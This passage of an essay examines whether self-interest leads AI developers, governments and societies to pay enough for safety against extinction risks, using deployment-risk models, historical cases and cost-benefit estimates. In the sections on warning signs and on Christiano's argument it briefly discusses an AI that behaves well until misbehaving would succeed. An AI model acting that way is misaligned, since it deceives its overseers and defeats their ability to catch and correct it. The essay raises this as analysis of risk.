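Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, came much closer to accepting the argument. In an August 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he guessed there was roughly a 90 percent chance that advanced AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even if those already worried about the long-term future did nothing more. His main reason was that AI would develop gradually, so developers would notice failures and correct them. He expected them to be careful because, in the interviewers' summary, "human extinction would be just as bad for them as for everyone else".

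Shah later said he might have answered 80 or 95 percent at another time of day, in a comment on a post about the interview written by Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers. He now leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, one of the companies he had predicted would be careful. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025, he still thought this kind of catastrophe plausible but unlikely, though he said more than before about why a company that cares may be slow to act.

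### Dreading a disaster and still risking it

Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher whom Muehlhauser quoted, put the first premise simply. She said that somebody would have profited if the Germans had got the bomb and conquered the world, but "if AI runs away and kills everyone, there's nobody who profits". That is true of the catastrophe itself, but people who risk a catastrophe can profit for as long as it doesn't happen.

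AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, develops this point. Grace imagines someone deciding whether to deploy the largest AI model yet built. This person believes that models become an existential threat at some size, and sees a 1 percent chance that this one is big enough. Calling off the project would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career. Because the risk is only 1 percent, they would have to value humanity's future a hundred times as much as their career before stopping became the better choice, so they go ahead.

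Now take someone who cares about nobody else. Suppose the head of a company values the success of a project at 5 percent of their own life, meaning that they would give up two of their remaining forty years for it. If G is the gain, as a fraction of a life, and p is the chance that the project kills them, they go ahead whenever

G > p

and so accept any risk up to 5 percent. (If they can enjoy the gain only by surviving, the limit is G/(1 + G), or about 4.8 percent.)

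If the project carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, the company head gains 5 percent of a life and loses 1 percent on average, so taking the risk is in their interest. Everyone else's death is an externality to them. In a world of 8 billion people, a 1 percent risk of extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as in the Second World War. If nobody else gained from the project, the highest risk worth taking for humanity as a whole would be 0.05 divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 160 billion.

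The gap between those two limits depends on who receives the gain. If the project made every life 5 percent better, everyone now alive could accept the same 5 percent risk by the same reasoning, and only the interests of people not yet born would be left out. Developers often say that their technology will benefit everybody. To the extent that they are right, their interests are closer to those of other living people.

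Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took this line of thought much further. He considered only the interests of people now alive. Without superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities), he supposed, the average person has 40 years left. If it arrived and went well, it might cure ageing and leave everyone with the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

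(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at any risk below these limits, because waiting may make the technology safer, and in many of his later calculations a delay of some years is best. But his simple model turns the first premise around. A ruler of 75 with ten years to live has very little to lose and perhaps centuries to gain, so fear of death is a reason to gamble.

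People respond to such odds very differently. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025) thought some people would happily accept a 50 percent chance of death for a 50 percent chance of a superintelligence that does what people want, while others would refuse even a 10 percent risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, called the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's imagined ruler also wants to go on living, but draws the opposite conclusion about rushing.

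Self-interested actors may take larger gambles than humanity should even when nobody is promising them centuries of life. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* treats the decision as one of timing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Waiting makes the system safer, but something else may destroy you while you wait. If that other danger has a hazard rate of λ a year, and safety work shrinks the danger of the system at a rate of γ a year, the best moment to deploy comes when the danger of the system has fallen to

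λ / (λ + γ).

If λ is 0.1 percent for humanity as a whole and γ is 10 percent, the acceptable risk is about 1 percent. A government worried about being destroyed in a war might put its own λ at 1 percent, and would deploy at a risk of about 9 percent. This is not reckless by the government's own standards, because it faces dangers that humanity would survive.

All these limits rise again if people believe that someone else will take the same risk anyway. Return to the company head with the 5 percent gain, and suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance that another company will build an equally dangerous system whatever they do. Then stopping would remove only a tenth of the danger. A project with a 1 percent risk seems to add only 0.1 percent, and the company head would go ahead even with a system that had close to a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. If several developers reason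 this way, they all build, and each has made the others' belief true. (Rivalry makes matters worse, since each may also fear what the others would do with the technology.)

In a passage that Muehlhauser quoted, the economist James Miller described a gambler who is considering a horse with poor odds and then reads in the small print that the world will end if she loses. It then makes sense for her to bet everything, because if she loses, she will have no use for the money anyway. The analogy is fair for an investor whose stake is too small to affect the outcome, but it fits the people who run a project less well because their decisions change the odds.

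The first premise is true in a weaker form. Self-interest limits the risks that leaders knowingly take, and hardly anyone would accept a 50% chance of dying this year in return for a larger company. But for leaders with ordinary ambitions the limit is a few percent, which is a very large risk for everyone else to bear, and it is higher for those who expect a great reward or think the danger is unavoidable.

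### Seeing it coming

Shah's optimism depended heavily on the second premise. He expected AI systems to fail in small ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and he expected developers to learn from the small failures. In 2019 he said that if AI could jump within a week from below human ability to far above it, he would put the chance of doom at something like 70 percent.

Some dangers do give small warnings. When one aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers change the design of the others. Astronomers can track asteroids decades before an impact. An engineered germ might give no warning, since the first outbreak could be the pandemic. AI could fall into either group. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, the transcript of his 2025 interview, Shah expects many of the problems to show up in advance, but he concedes that an AI hostile to human interests might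 behave well until it had the power to succeed. In that case, developers could find and fix many small failures and still learn little about the catastrophic one.

Muehlhauser gave more than a 10 percent chance that AI would arrive without visible signals. So far AI has improved in public and fairly steadily, so the hopeful sketch has done better on this point than he feared. The signals have also changed researchers' views about safety. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers on what had changed their minds, and Shah recalls that, with about one exception, they named an improvement in what AI could do, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

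But improvements like these also show how valuable the technology is. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND Corporation exercises in which participants advised the US government on a crisis over AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

Leaders also have to decide whom to believe. *Difficulties of eschatological policy making*, by Noosphere89, summarizes Jack Clark's explanation of why policymakers find this so hard. According to Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, each group of AI experts thinks the other is wildly wrong, and events provide little feedback on who is right. Muehlhauser's rule about Nobel prizes doesn't help much when prize-winners disagree.

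People can see a danger clearly and still do little about it if they think it improbable. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) reports the lessons that Jonah Sinick, whom Muehlhauser had asked to look for historical parallels, drew from the 2008 financial crisis. Brooksley Born, an American regulator, had warned about excessive borrowing, and senior officials ignored her. Sinick thought the causes included overconfidence and a feeling that the problem belonged to somebody else. He suspected that people would treat AI the same way. Anyone who thought the risk was large would work on it to save their own life, but someone who thought it was small might reason that it probably wouldn't hurt them and that somebody else should deal with it.

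This fits the arithmetic above, because a danger that seems to be 1 percent gives a person only a hundredth of the motive that certain death would. Fortune (2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed a 2023 statement that treated reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Google DeepMind has kept building AI. This shows that people can acknowledge a risk of extinction and continue the work that creates it. It doesn't prove that they ignore the danger, because some signers may believe that they are making the technology safer than others would.

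### What protection costs and whether it works

Muehlhauser's main objection to the hopeful sketch was that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he cited the financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War. These cases don't test the self-interest argument equally well. As Sinick noted, most of the harm from climate change will fall on people in poor countries, so the politicians deciding about it have little at stake personally. The financial crisis threatened hardly anyone's life, and some of the people who helped cause it received large bonuses. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is a better test, because the leaders on both sides could have died. Sinick judged that even if the chance of all-out war was only about 1 percent, their conduct was evidence against trusting elites with AI, though he called this a guess based on a shallow investigation.

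Leaders have done better when protection was cheap. By 1966 smallpox was killing about two million people a year, hardly any of them in rich countries. But rich countries still had to vaccinate their own citizens in case a traveller brought the virus in, which cost the United States about $100 million in 1968. Eradicating the disease cost the whole world about $300 million over roughly a decade. The United States could have paid for all of it and recovered the money in a few years, so self-interest was reason enough to fund the campaign, although many altruists also took part.

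The ozone layer is a similar but harder case. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, might be destroying it. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and in 1987, thirteen years after the first warning, governments agreed on a treaty to cut production of the gases. Manufacturers developed substitutes at a bearable price. MIRI's review called this a possible example of a surprisingly swift response, but noted that people still dispute whether it was prompt enough.

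In 2019, Shah offered research on fairness as an encouraging precedent for AI safety. Researchers had noticed that AI systems treated some groups of people unfairly, and a great deal of research on the problem followed. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, and Shah thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example supports his claim that developers work on problems they notice. But leaving a product in use while researchers look for a remedy is reasonable only if its faults are survivable.

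By 2025 he had seen the work from inside an AI company. He told Wiblin that AI companies "do care", but that outsiders would do better to think of them as apathetic. A company like his has to produce a single model that follows instructions, runs fast, speaks many languages and meets perhaps a hundred other requirements. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly upset several of the others. So the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, and someone who wants another must show exactly what to do and why it won't do damage elsewhere. On this account the third premise can fail even when everyone means well and the company has plenty of money, because its engineers are short of time and attention.

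Even leaders who try to protect themselves may choose the wrong measures or act too late. Muehlhauser expected their safety measures to be insufficient, though he didn't elaborate. The cryptographer Wei Dai, whom he also quoted, imagined elites scrambling at the last minute to slow AI down and find ways of controlling it, probably too late to matter. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) describes interviews with 16 people in government, civil society and business. One of them, a policy lead at the United Nations, made a similar complaint about pandemics: "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

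Money and time may still not be enough. 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, from 2023, reports Shah's view that even if somebody knows how to make AI safe, the managers of AI laboratories must still pick the right methods and apply them properly. In 2025 he added that if AI speeds up research, safety researchers can use it to keep pace with everyone else, but he doubted that people working on regulation would be as willing to use it.

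Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best reply to these doubts in a passage that Muehlhauser quoted. He argued that an AI system is less useful if people can't control it properly, so developers have a commercial reason to improve control as well as power. He also expected them to have practised on slightly easier problems with slightly smaller consequences. His argument seems right for any fault that customers can notice, but it is much less reassuring about an AI that behaves well until misbehaving would succeed, because customers would be satisfied with it until then.

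### Two warnings before 1914

Europe's leaders had a chance to act on a version of the self-interest argument before the First World War. Jan Bloch, a banker and railway financier in Russian-ruled Poland, published a six-volume study of future war in 1898. He predicted that modern rifles and artillery would make attacks across open ground murderous, that soldiers would dig in, that officers would die at a very high rate and that the fighting would reach a stalemate. He also thought that states could not command armies of millions once the officers were dead, or feed their populations with trade cut off and farm workers at the front. He concluded that war between great powers had become "impossible alike from a military, economic, and political point of view". He meant that they could no longer fight one to any useful result and that trying would be suicide, which he did not expect them to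 choose.

The English journalist Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer paid. The wealth of a modern country lay in credit and trade, which a conqueror would destroy by seizing them, and the damage would spread to the conqueror's own banks. The illusion was the belief that a nation could enrich itself by war, and Angell thought war remained a real danger for as long as people held that belief. He is often wrongly remembered as having said that war had become impossible.

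The war began in 1914 and killed roughly ten million soldiers. Bloch was right about the trenches, the stalemate and the officers, but he underestimated how much states could endure. Governments raised and supplied armies of millions for four years, though many civilians went hungry. Angell was largely right about the economics, and Britain and France won but ended the war deep in debt.

The rulers had as much reason to fear the war as Bloch supposed. The German, Austrian and Russian emperors all lost their thrones, and revolutionaries shot the Russian emperor and his family. They had also been warned. Bloch's work was well known in Russia, whose tsar called an international peace conference in 1899. Helmuth von Moltke, who became head of the German general staff in 1906, had predicted a long struggle that would exhaust Germany even if it won. Weeks before the war began, the German chancellor,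 Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, said that a world war would topple many thrones. Other leaders expected a quick victory, but some of the people who made the decisions had described the disaster quite accurately.

The third premise was the main one that failed. Avoiding war meant backing down, and several governments thought they would lose too much by doing so. Austria-Hungary's leaders feared that their empire would break up if they let Serbia defy them, and German generals feared that Russia would soon be too strong to beat. Both saw war as a possible disaster and backing down as a certain loss.

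The First World War is not a full test of the self-interest argument, because the rulers did not expect to die. Wilhelm II, the German emperor, lived in comfortable exile in the Netherlands until 1941, but extinction would leave nowhere to go into exile. The argument gets some support from the decade before 1914, when the great powers came through several crises without fighting one another, perhaps because they were afraid. But if fear keeps the peace in nine crises out of ten, the chance that it fails at least once in five crises is still 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. Europe could survive such a failure, and it went through a second one twenty-one years after the first war ended.

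### Where self-interest can be relied on

The self-interest argument is strongest when one person or group makes the decision, the danger is visible and near, and safety requires little sacrifice. For example, a pilot who sees ice on the wings before take-off delays the flight, because the pilot would die in a crash and nobody else will take off in the aircraft if the pilot refuses.

The physicists who calculated that the first atomic test would not ignite the atmosphere were in much the same position. A single project controlled the test, the fire would have killed them at once, and checking required only calculation. Even so, Sinick thought they had dismissed the danger without much double-checking. A commenter on *Elites and AI* also pointed out that the formal report is dated August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. Self-interest was enough to make the physicists work out an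 answer, but apparently not to make them write it up before the test.

The argument weakens quickly if any of these conditions fails. When there is more than one decision-maker, each can say that the others will go ahead anyway. When the danger is small or decades away, a decision-maker may care more about their career, and when safety is expensive, even someone who expects the disaster may prefer to take the chance. In a large class of scenarios, Grace expected the harm from AI to come decades after the decisions that caused it. Many people now expect dangerous AI much sooner, which ought to make its developers more careful for their own sake. But it may also make them hurry if they think the rewards are equally close.

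A small number of people control the most dangerous technologies. FJehn points out that the United States and Russia hold almost 90 percent of all nuclear weapons and that very few companies build the most powerful AI models. So only a few people need to have the right incentives, though they also profit most from taking the risk. Concentrated power can also remove safeguards. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Most presidents would want to live, but one who is mistaken or deluded could still give the order.

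## How much safety a self-interested society would pay for

A society may neglect a danger because its members don't think safety is worth the price, or because they can't get one another to pay for it. To tell these apart, economists imagine a whole country deciding as one person who knows the risks and cares only about people now alive. If this person would spend far more on preventing catastrophes than real governments do, then citizens have enough at stake to justify more spending, and governments must be spending so little for some other reason.

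### What people pay to avoid small risks

The value of a statistical life is how much people or governments will pay, per death avoided, to reduce small risks of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 of pay for a job that lowers their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they give up $10 million, and on average one fewer of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, even though none of them has put a price on their own certain death.

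In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for safety, or they can look at what people spend on things like smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

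These figures come from risks of around 1 in 10,000 and may not hold for a risk of 1 in 100. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may not have $100,000 to avoid the larger one. The figures are also lower for poorer people, who have less money to spend on safety.

### Jones's calculation

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this method to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is about $85,000, but it is plausible because the average American would be protecting about forty remaining years of life. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 per person a year, which Jones puts at roughly 5 percent of GDP.

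Jones compares this with what Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic. They lost nearly 4 percent of GDP, mostly by cutting back on economic activity, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, and he notes that the pandemic was short.

Another weakness of the comparison is that people who stayed at home in April 2020 lowered their own chance of infection, whatever their neighbours did. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, the economists Jones cites for the size of the loss, found that legal orders explained only a small part of the fall in American shopping trips. People were mostly protecting themselves. Nobody can lower their own risk of extinction by staying at home, so the response to Covid shows that people value their lives highly,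 but not that they will pay for protection that everyone shares.

To get from the worth of safety to the right amount of spending, Jones needs to know what the money would achieve. His model has a single decision-maker who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk. The main inputs in the baseline case are these:

- The risk of extinction is 1 percent, and it arrives once, after ten years.
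- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
- A life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, which is $10 million divided by $56,000.
- Future generations count for nothing.

With these inputs, Jones finds that the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. He then ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP was justified in 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent, mainly those where the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it, the best amount was zero. Counting just one future generation, as large as today's population, raises the original 15.8 percent to 29.5 percent.

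The baseline answer seems inconsistent with the $10 million value of a life it starts from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. By Jones's figures, it would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. If all ten years' cost were included, the first dollar spent in the baseline case would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be zero. On a rough recalculation, spending would be worthwhile in fewer than a quarter of the random runs instead of two-thirds.

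The simple calculation therefore still holds, but only as an upper limit. A selfish society should be willing to pay about 5 percent of GDP for twenty years to remove a 1 percent risk completely. If the money removes only a tenth of the risk, the society should pay at most a tenth as much. Jones's baseline also uses a quite pessimistic assumption, that removing a quarter of the danger takes a year's GDP, almost $30 trillion. If the first few billion dollars go to unusually good projects, their benefits could far exceed their cost, even where spending trillions would not be worthwhile.

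### A package with a price

To assess particular projects, Shulman and Thornley first estimate the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give about 17 percent for the century, or 1.85 percent for a decade if the risk stays constant. Since such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, an average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

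Their package includes prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, taking American nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Nearly all of this would go to pandemic defence, with no more than about $10 billion each for the nuclear and AI measures.

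Shulman and Thornley assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average. They value each at $7 million, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, which gives $1.27 trillion. Government analysts also discount later benefits, and at the high rate of 7 percent a year for ten years the total shrinks to

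$1.27 trillion / 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even if nobody cared about later generations. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With a life valued at $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

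The 0.1-point reduction is their judgement, and no experiment supports it. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by only about 0.005 points, so Shulman and Thornley expect the same money to reduce risk roughly twenty times as much, though across a wider set of dangers. But the package doesn't need the full 0.1 points to break even for Americans now alive. It needs to remove about 4 percent of the decade's risk, which seems a modest requirement for the first large sum anyone spends on reducing it.

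The case for spending is stronger for ordinary pandemics. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, which suggests a chance of 1 percent a year. Lowering that chance by a fifth, to 0.8 percent, would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic part of the package would cost. This argument doesn't depend on the chance of extinction, so a government could accept it even if it thought Ord's figures were far too high.

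The calculation counts only American lives, although about 96 percent of the people the package would protect live elsewhere. Some projects would therefore be too expensive for one country but well worth the cost for a group of countries. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a project that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, the United States should not pay for it alone but should join a coalition that shared the cost.

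### What governments and companies spend

One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, as DT Next's *Future-proofing* notes in an article on Jones's research. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post from October 2025, finds that Jones's recommended spending is more than 1,000 times what AI safety actually receives. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 on work aimed specifically at existential risk.

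Such counts leave out a lot, including the product testing that companies do partly to please customers, health departments' monitoring of ordinary outbreaks, and the cost of regulations, which appears in no safety budget. But even if the true total in 2020 was a hundred times Ord's figure, it would have been only $10 billion, a quarter of what Shulman and Thornley's package would cost the United States each year.

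Much more money goes into making AI more powerful. Goldman Sachs projects about $1 trillion of AI-related investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts total federal contracts and grants for AI at $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, only a small part of which was for safety. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone.

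These figures show that $300 billion a year is affordable, but AI safety may not have enough trained people or good projects to spend it well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also concludes that current efforts are too small, and that even an improbable catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety. Current spending is so low that the case for spending several times more is much stronger than the case for any particular share of GDP.

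A commenter on the forum post objected that charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates them by cost-effectiveness, save a life in a poor country for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of Jones's $10 million. That comparison matters to a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible, but it doesn't weaken the argument from self-interest, because Americans who pay for malaria nets in Malawi are not protecting themselves.

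Congress had a chance to fund the pandemic part of the package. Joe Biden's administration asked for $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness, in a budget it released while Covid-19 was still killing Americans, but Congress did not approve the money. Officials have their own reasons to neglect such spending, but voters clearly stood to benefit from it.

### Why danger might rise and then fall

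Perhaps societies spend little on safety because they are still too poor. Someone who has trouble paying the rent won't buy much insurance, and people a century from now may be shocked by how little we spent on precautions. If so, economic growth might eventually make self-interest sufficient.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, built a model of this idea. A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. A planner acting for everyone picks a number x between 0 and 1, the share of this potential that people actually consume. The rest goes on safety, either as spending or as income that people forgo because the planner has banned something dangerous. Consumption is therefore

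C = A x.

The yearly hazard rate δ is

δ = k A^α x^β,

where k is a constant. The exponent α measures how much better technology adds to the danger, and β measures how strongly restraint reduces it. The model requires β to be greater than α, and greater than 1. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and the planner halves x, consumption stays where it was and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × (1/2)^2, so it halves. A society that put all its new wealth into safety would thus become safer. If β were smaller than α, even that would fail, and people could survive in the long run only by giving up nearly all consumption.

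At first the planner keeps x at 1, sacrificing no consumption for safety, and the hazard rate grows as A^α. People are poor, so they value every bit of consumption highly, and the future they would be protecting is poor too. As they get richer, losing a little consumption matters less to them, and their lives become more worth protecting. Eventually the planner begins to lower x. The hazard rate then starts to fall, provided that the value of extra consumption drops quickly enough as people get richer.

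Economists call a rise followed by a fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality. Smoke in many cities followed such a curve, thickening as they industrialized and clearing once residents could afford cleaner fuel.

### How fast the danger falls

Suppose the value of one more unit of consumption is C^(−γ), where C is a person's consumption. If γ = 2, as Jones also assumes, doubling C cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter of what it was.

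When the planner raises x slightly, people gain A units of consumption for each unit of x, and each is worth (Ax)^(−γ). The hazard rate also goes up, by kβ A^α x^(β−1) for each unit of x. Let v be the value to the planner of everything that civilization still has ahead of it, which a catastrophe would destroy. At the best x the gain equals the loss:

A^(1−γ) x^(−γ) = v k β A^α x^(β−1).

Collecting the powers of x gives

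x^(β+γ−1) = A^(−(α+γ−1)) / (k β v).

If γ is greater than 1, there is a ceiling on how good life can get through consumption alone, so v levels off as people grow rich. Treating it as constant gives the late path:

- x varies as A^(−(α+γ−1)/(β+γ−1)).
- C, which is A times x, varies as A^((β−α)/(β+γ−1)).
- δ varies as A^(−(β−α)(γ−1)/(β+γ−1)).

The last line comes from substituting x into the hazard rate formula, and it matches the rate of decline that Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive.

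With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, the three exponents are −2/3, 1/3 and −1/3. So when technology grows eightfold, x falls to a quarter of its earlier value, consumption doubles and the hazard rate halves. The halving matches the hazard formula, since 8 × (1/4)^2 = 1/2. Consumption would have grown eightfold if x had not fallen. If people consumed everything at the start, they now give up three-quarters of what they could consume.

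At 2 percent growth a year, technology takes about 104 years to grow eightfold, so the hazard rate halves about once a century. If the rate starts at 0.1 percent a year, it adds up to 0.15 over all future years, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−0.15), or about 86 percent. A hazard rate that stayed at 0.1 percent would leave a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost none of surviving ten thousand.

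The result depends on γ. When γ is below 1, people never tire of consumption and the hazard rate settles above zero, so a catastrophe eventually comes. When γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls to zero, but too slowly to prevent a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, a central estimate from research on how people save and spend. Their illustration starts in 1949, with a hazard rate that is 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall around 2049. In it, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. They chose several inputs to produce a clear picture, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

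In the illustration, the planner also spends nothing on safety until the danger peaks, which would make today's neglect sensible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and explain that it comes from the shape of the hazard formula when x is near 1. If the first small precautions are very effective, the planner buys some of them much earlier, as Shulman and Thornley recommend. The model's timing of safety spending is less reliable than its finding that rich societies would want more safety than poor ones.

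### Whether to hurry

If wealth brings safety, getting rich sooner might reduce the danger. In the example above, doubling the growth rate to 4 percent halves the total later risk to 0.075 and raises the chance of survival from 86 to 93 percent, because society passes through each dangerous level of technology in half the time. The benefit is smaller in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own illustration, where a sudden ten-year leap forward today adds about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of survival.

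This works because the danger in the model is state risk, which comes from technology that already exists, like a stockpile of warheads. Transition risk comes from developing something new, like a draw from Bostrom's urn. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, faster development only brings the same dangers sooner. If doing many experiments at once makes each more dangerous, faster development increases the total risk.

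Both kinds of risk can be present at once. Suppose that at 2 percent growth, passing through one stage of technology carries a 4 percent state risk and a 1 percent transition risk, for a total of 5 percent. Doubling the speed halves the state risk, and suppose it also doubles the transition risk. At 4 percent growth, each risk is then 2 percent, for a total of 4 percent. At 8 percent growth, the state risk is 1 percent and the transition risk is 4 percent, which brings the total back to 5 percent and makes the middle speed the safest of the three.

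The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less risk. A safest rate above zero means that stopping growth forever isn't the safest choice, but it doesn't show whether the present rate is too slow or too fast. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on that version, therefore goes too far when it says "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun" and treats the result as advice to accelerate.

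Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a more careful claim, which is about speeding up all technology evenly. In one of their examples, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. AI could resemble this example if its power grows faster than anyone's ability to control it. In their model, growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict rules sooner, so they do not oppose regulation.

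The result also fails if policy is bad enough for long enough. The planner may care little about the distant future, but must at some point weigh consumption against safety sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that real policy is far from this standard. Trammell also helped with *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version. It says the model's perfect decisions are best read as a "best case" for coordination. The critique considers the model's most robust conclusion to be that people who are better off care more about preserving their future, and treats the finer predictions as weak evidence.

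According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that in Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model the risk comes from consumption, whereas new technology probably causes the worst of it. The later model makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, which answers this objection. A second objection, about timing, is harder to answer. In the discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, posted in 2019, one commenter noted that if AI brings the crisis within 50 to 100 years, the safety that wealth would have bought may come too late.

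The chance that a catastrophe ever happens also differs from the risk to people now alive. In the same discussion, Trammell guessed that most of the danger at any moment comes from things like existing nuclear weapons. If that danger were 1 percent a century, he suggested, halting growth might reduce it to 0.8 percent. At that rate, humanity would have about a 45 percent chance of lasting ten thousand years. A selfish sixty-year-old could reasonably prefer such a halt to rapid growth that was dangerous now and brought safety only in their great-grandchildren's time, unless they hoped, like Bostrom's ageing ruler, that rapid growth would greatly lengthen their own life.

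### A planner nobody has

Shulman made a more basic objection, which a commenter quoted under the 2019 draft. In the model, one global decision-maker sets safety policy, and Shulman thought this "is assuming away approximately all of the problem." A planner acting for the whole world would build no nuclear weapons, because they make sense only against somebody else. But a government that fears conquest may accept a risk of global catastrophe, however rich its citizens are.

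Shulman thought that the sensible regulators of a world state would devote immense resources to avoiding even a 1 percent chance of destroying society, which fits well with the cost-benefit argument he later made with Thornley. People now alive have enough at stake to pay for a lot of safety, so other obstacles must be stopping them. Even the largest country has only a small share of the people at risk, politicians think about their term of office, and rivals fear falling behind.

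Another participant agreed that countries coordinate badly but thought impatience mattered more. If the United States cared about foreigners as much as its own citizens, it might be willing to pay about ten times as much for safety. If it cared about later generations as much as the present one, the increase could be many times larger. Shulman replied that caring about the distant future gives people more reason to avoid destroying the world, but also more reason to fight if they believe the winner will shape the next million years.

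Experience supports part of the model and part of Shulman's objection. Americans spent about 5 percent of GDP on health care in 1960 and spend about 18 percent now, so people buy more protection for themselves as they get richer. They have also paid for cleaner air at home, and American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, have fallen by about 90 percent since 1970. But annual global carbon dioxide emissions have roughly quadrupled since 1960, even as the world has grown far richer. The American government could order its own power stations to remove the sulphur, but no government can order the whole world to cut its carbon dioxide emissions.

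Nuclear weapons are an even harder case, because wealth helped to pay for them. The United States and the Soviet Union were both much richer in 1985 than in 1950, and their combined arsenals had grown from a few hundred warheads to more than 60,000. The rising danger fits the early part of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's curve, but its cause does not, because each government built warheads in response to the other's rather than to let its citizens consume more.

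## Why rivals who both fear a disaster may still risk it

The leaders who built up the American and Soviet arsenals wanted to survive. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show how rivals end up in an arms race even when neither side is reckless or misinformed.

### Two states and a prize

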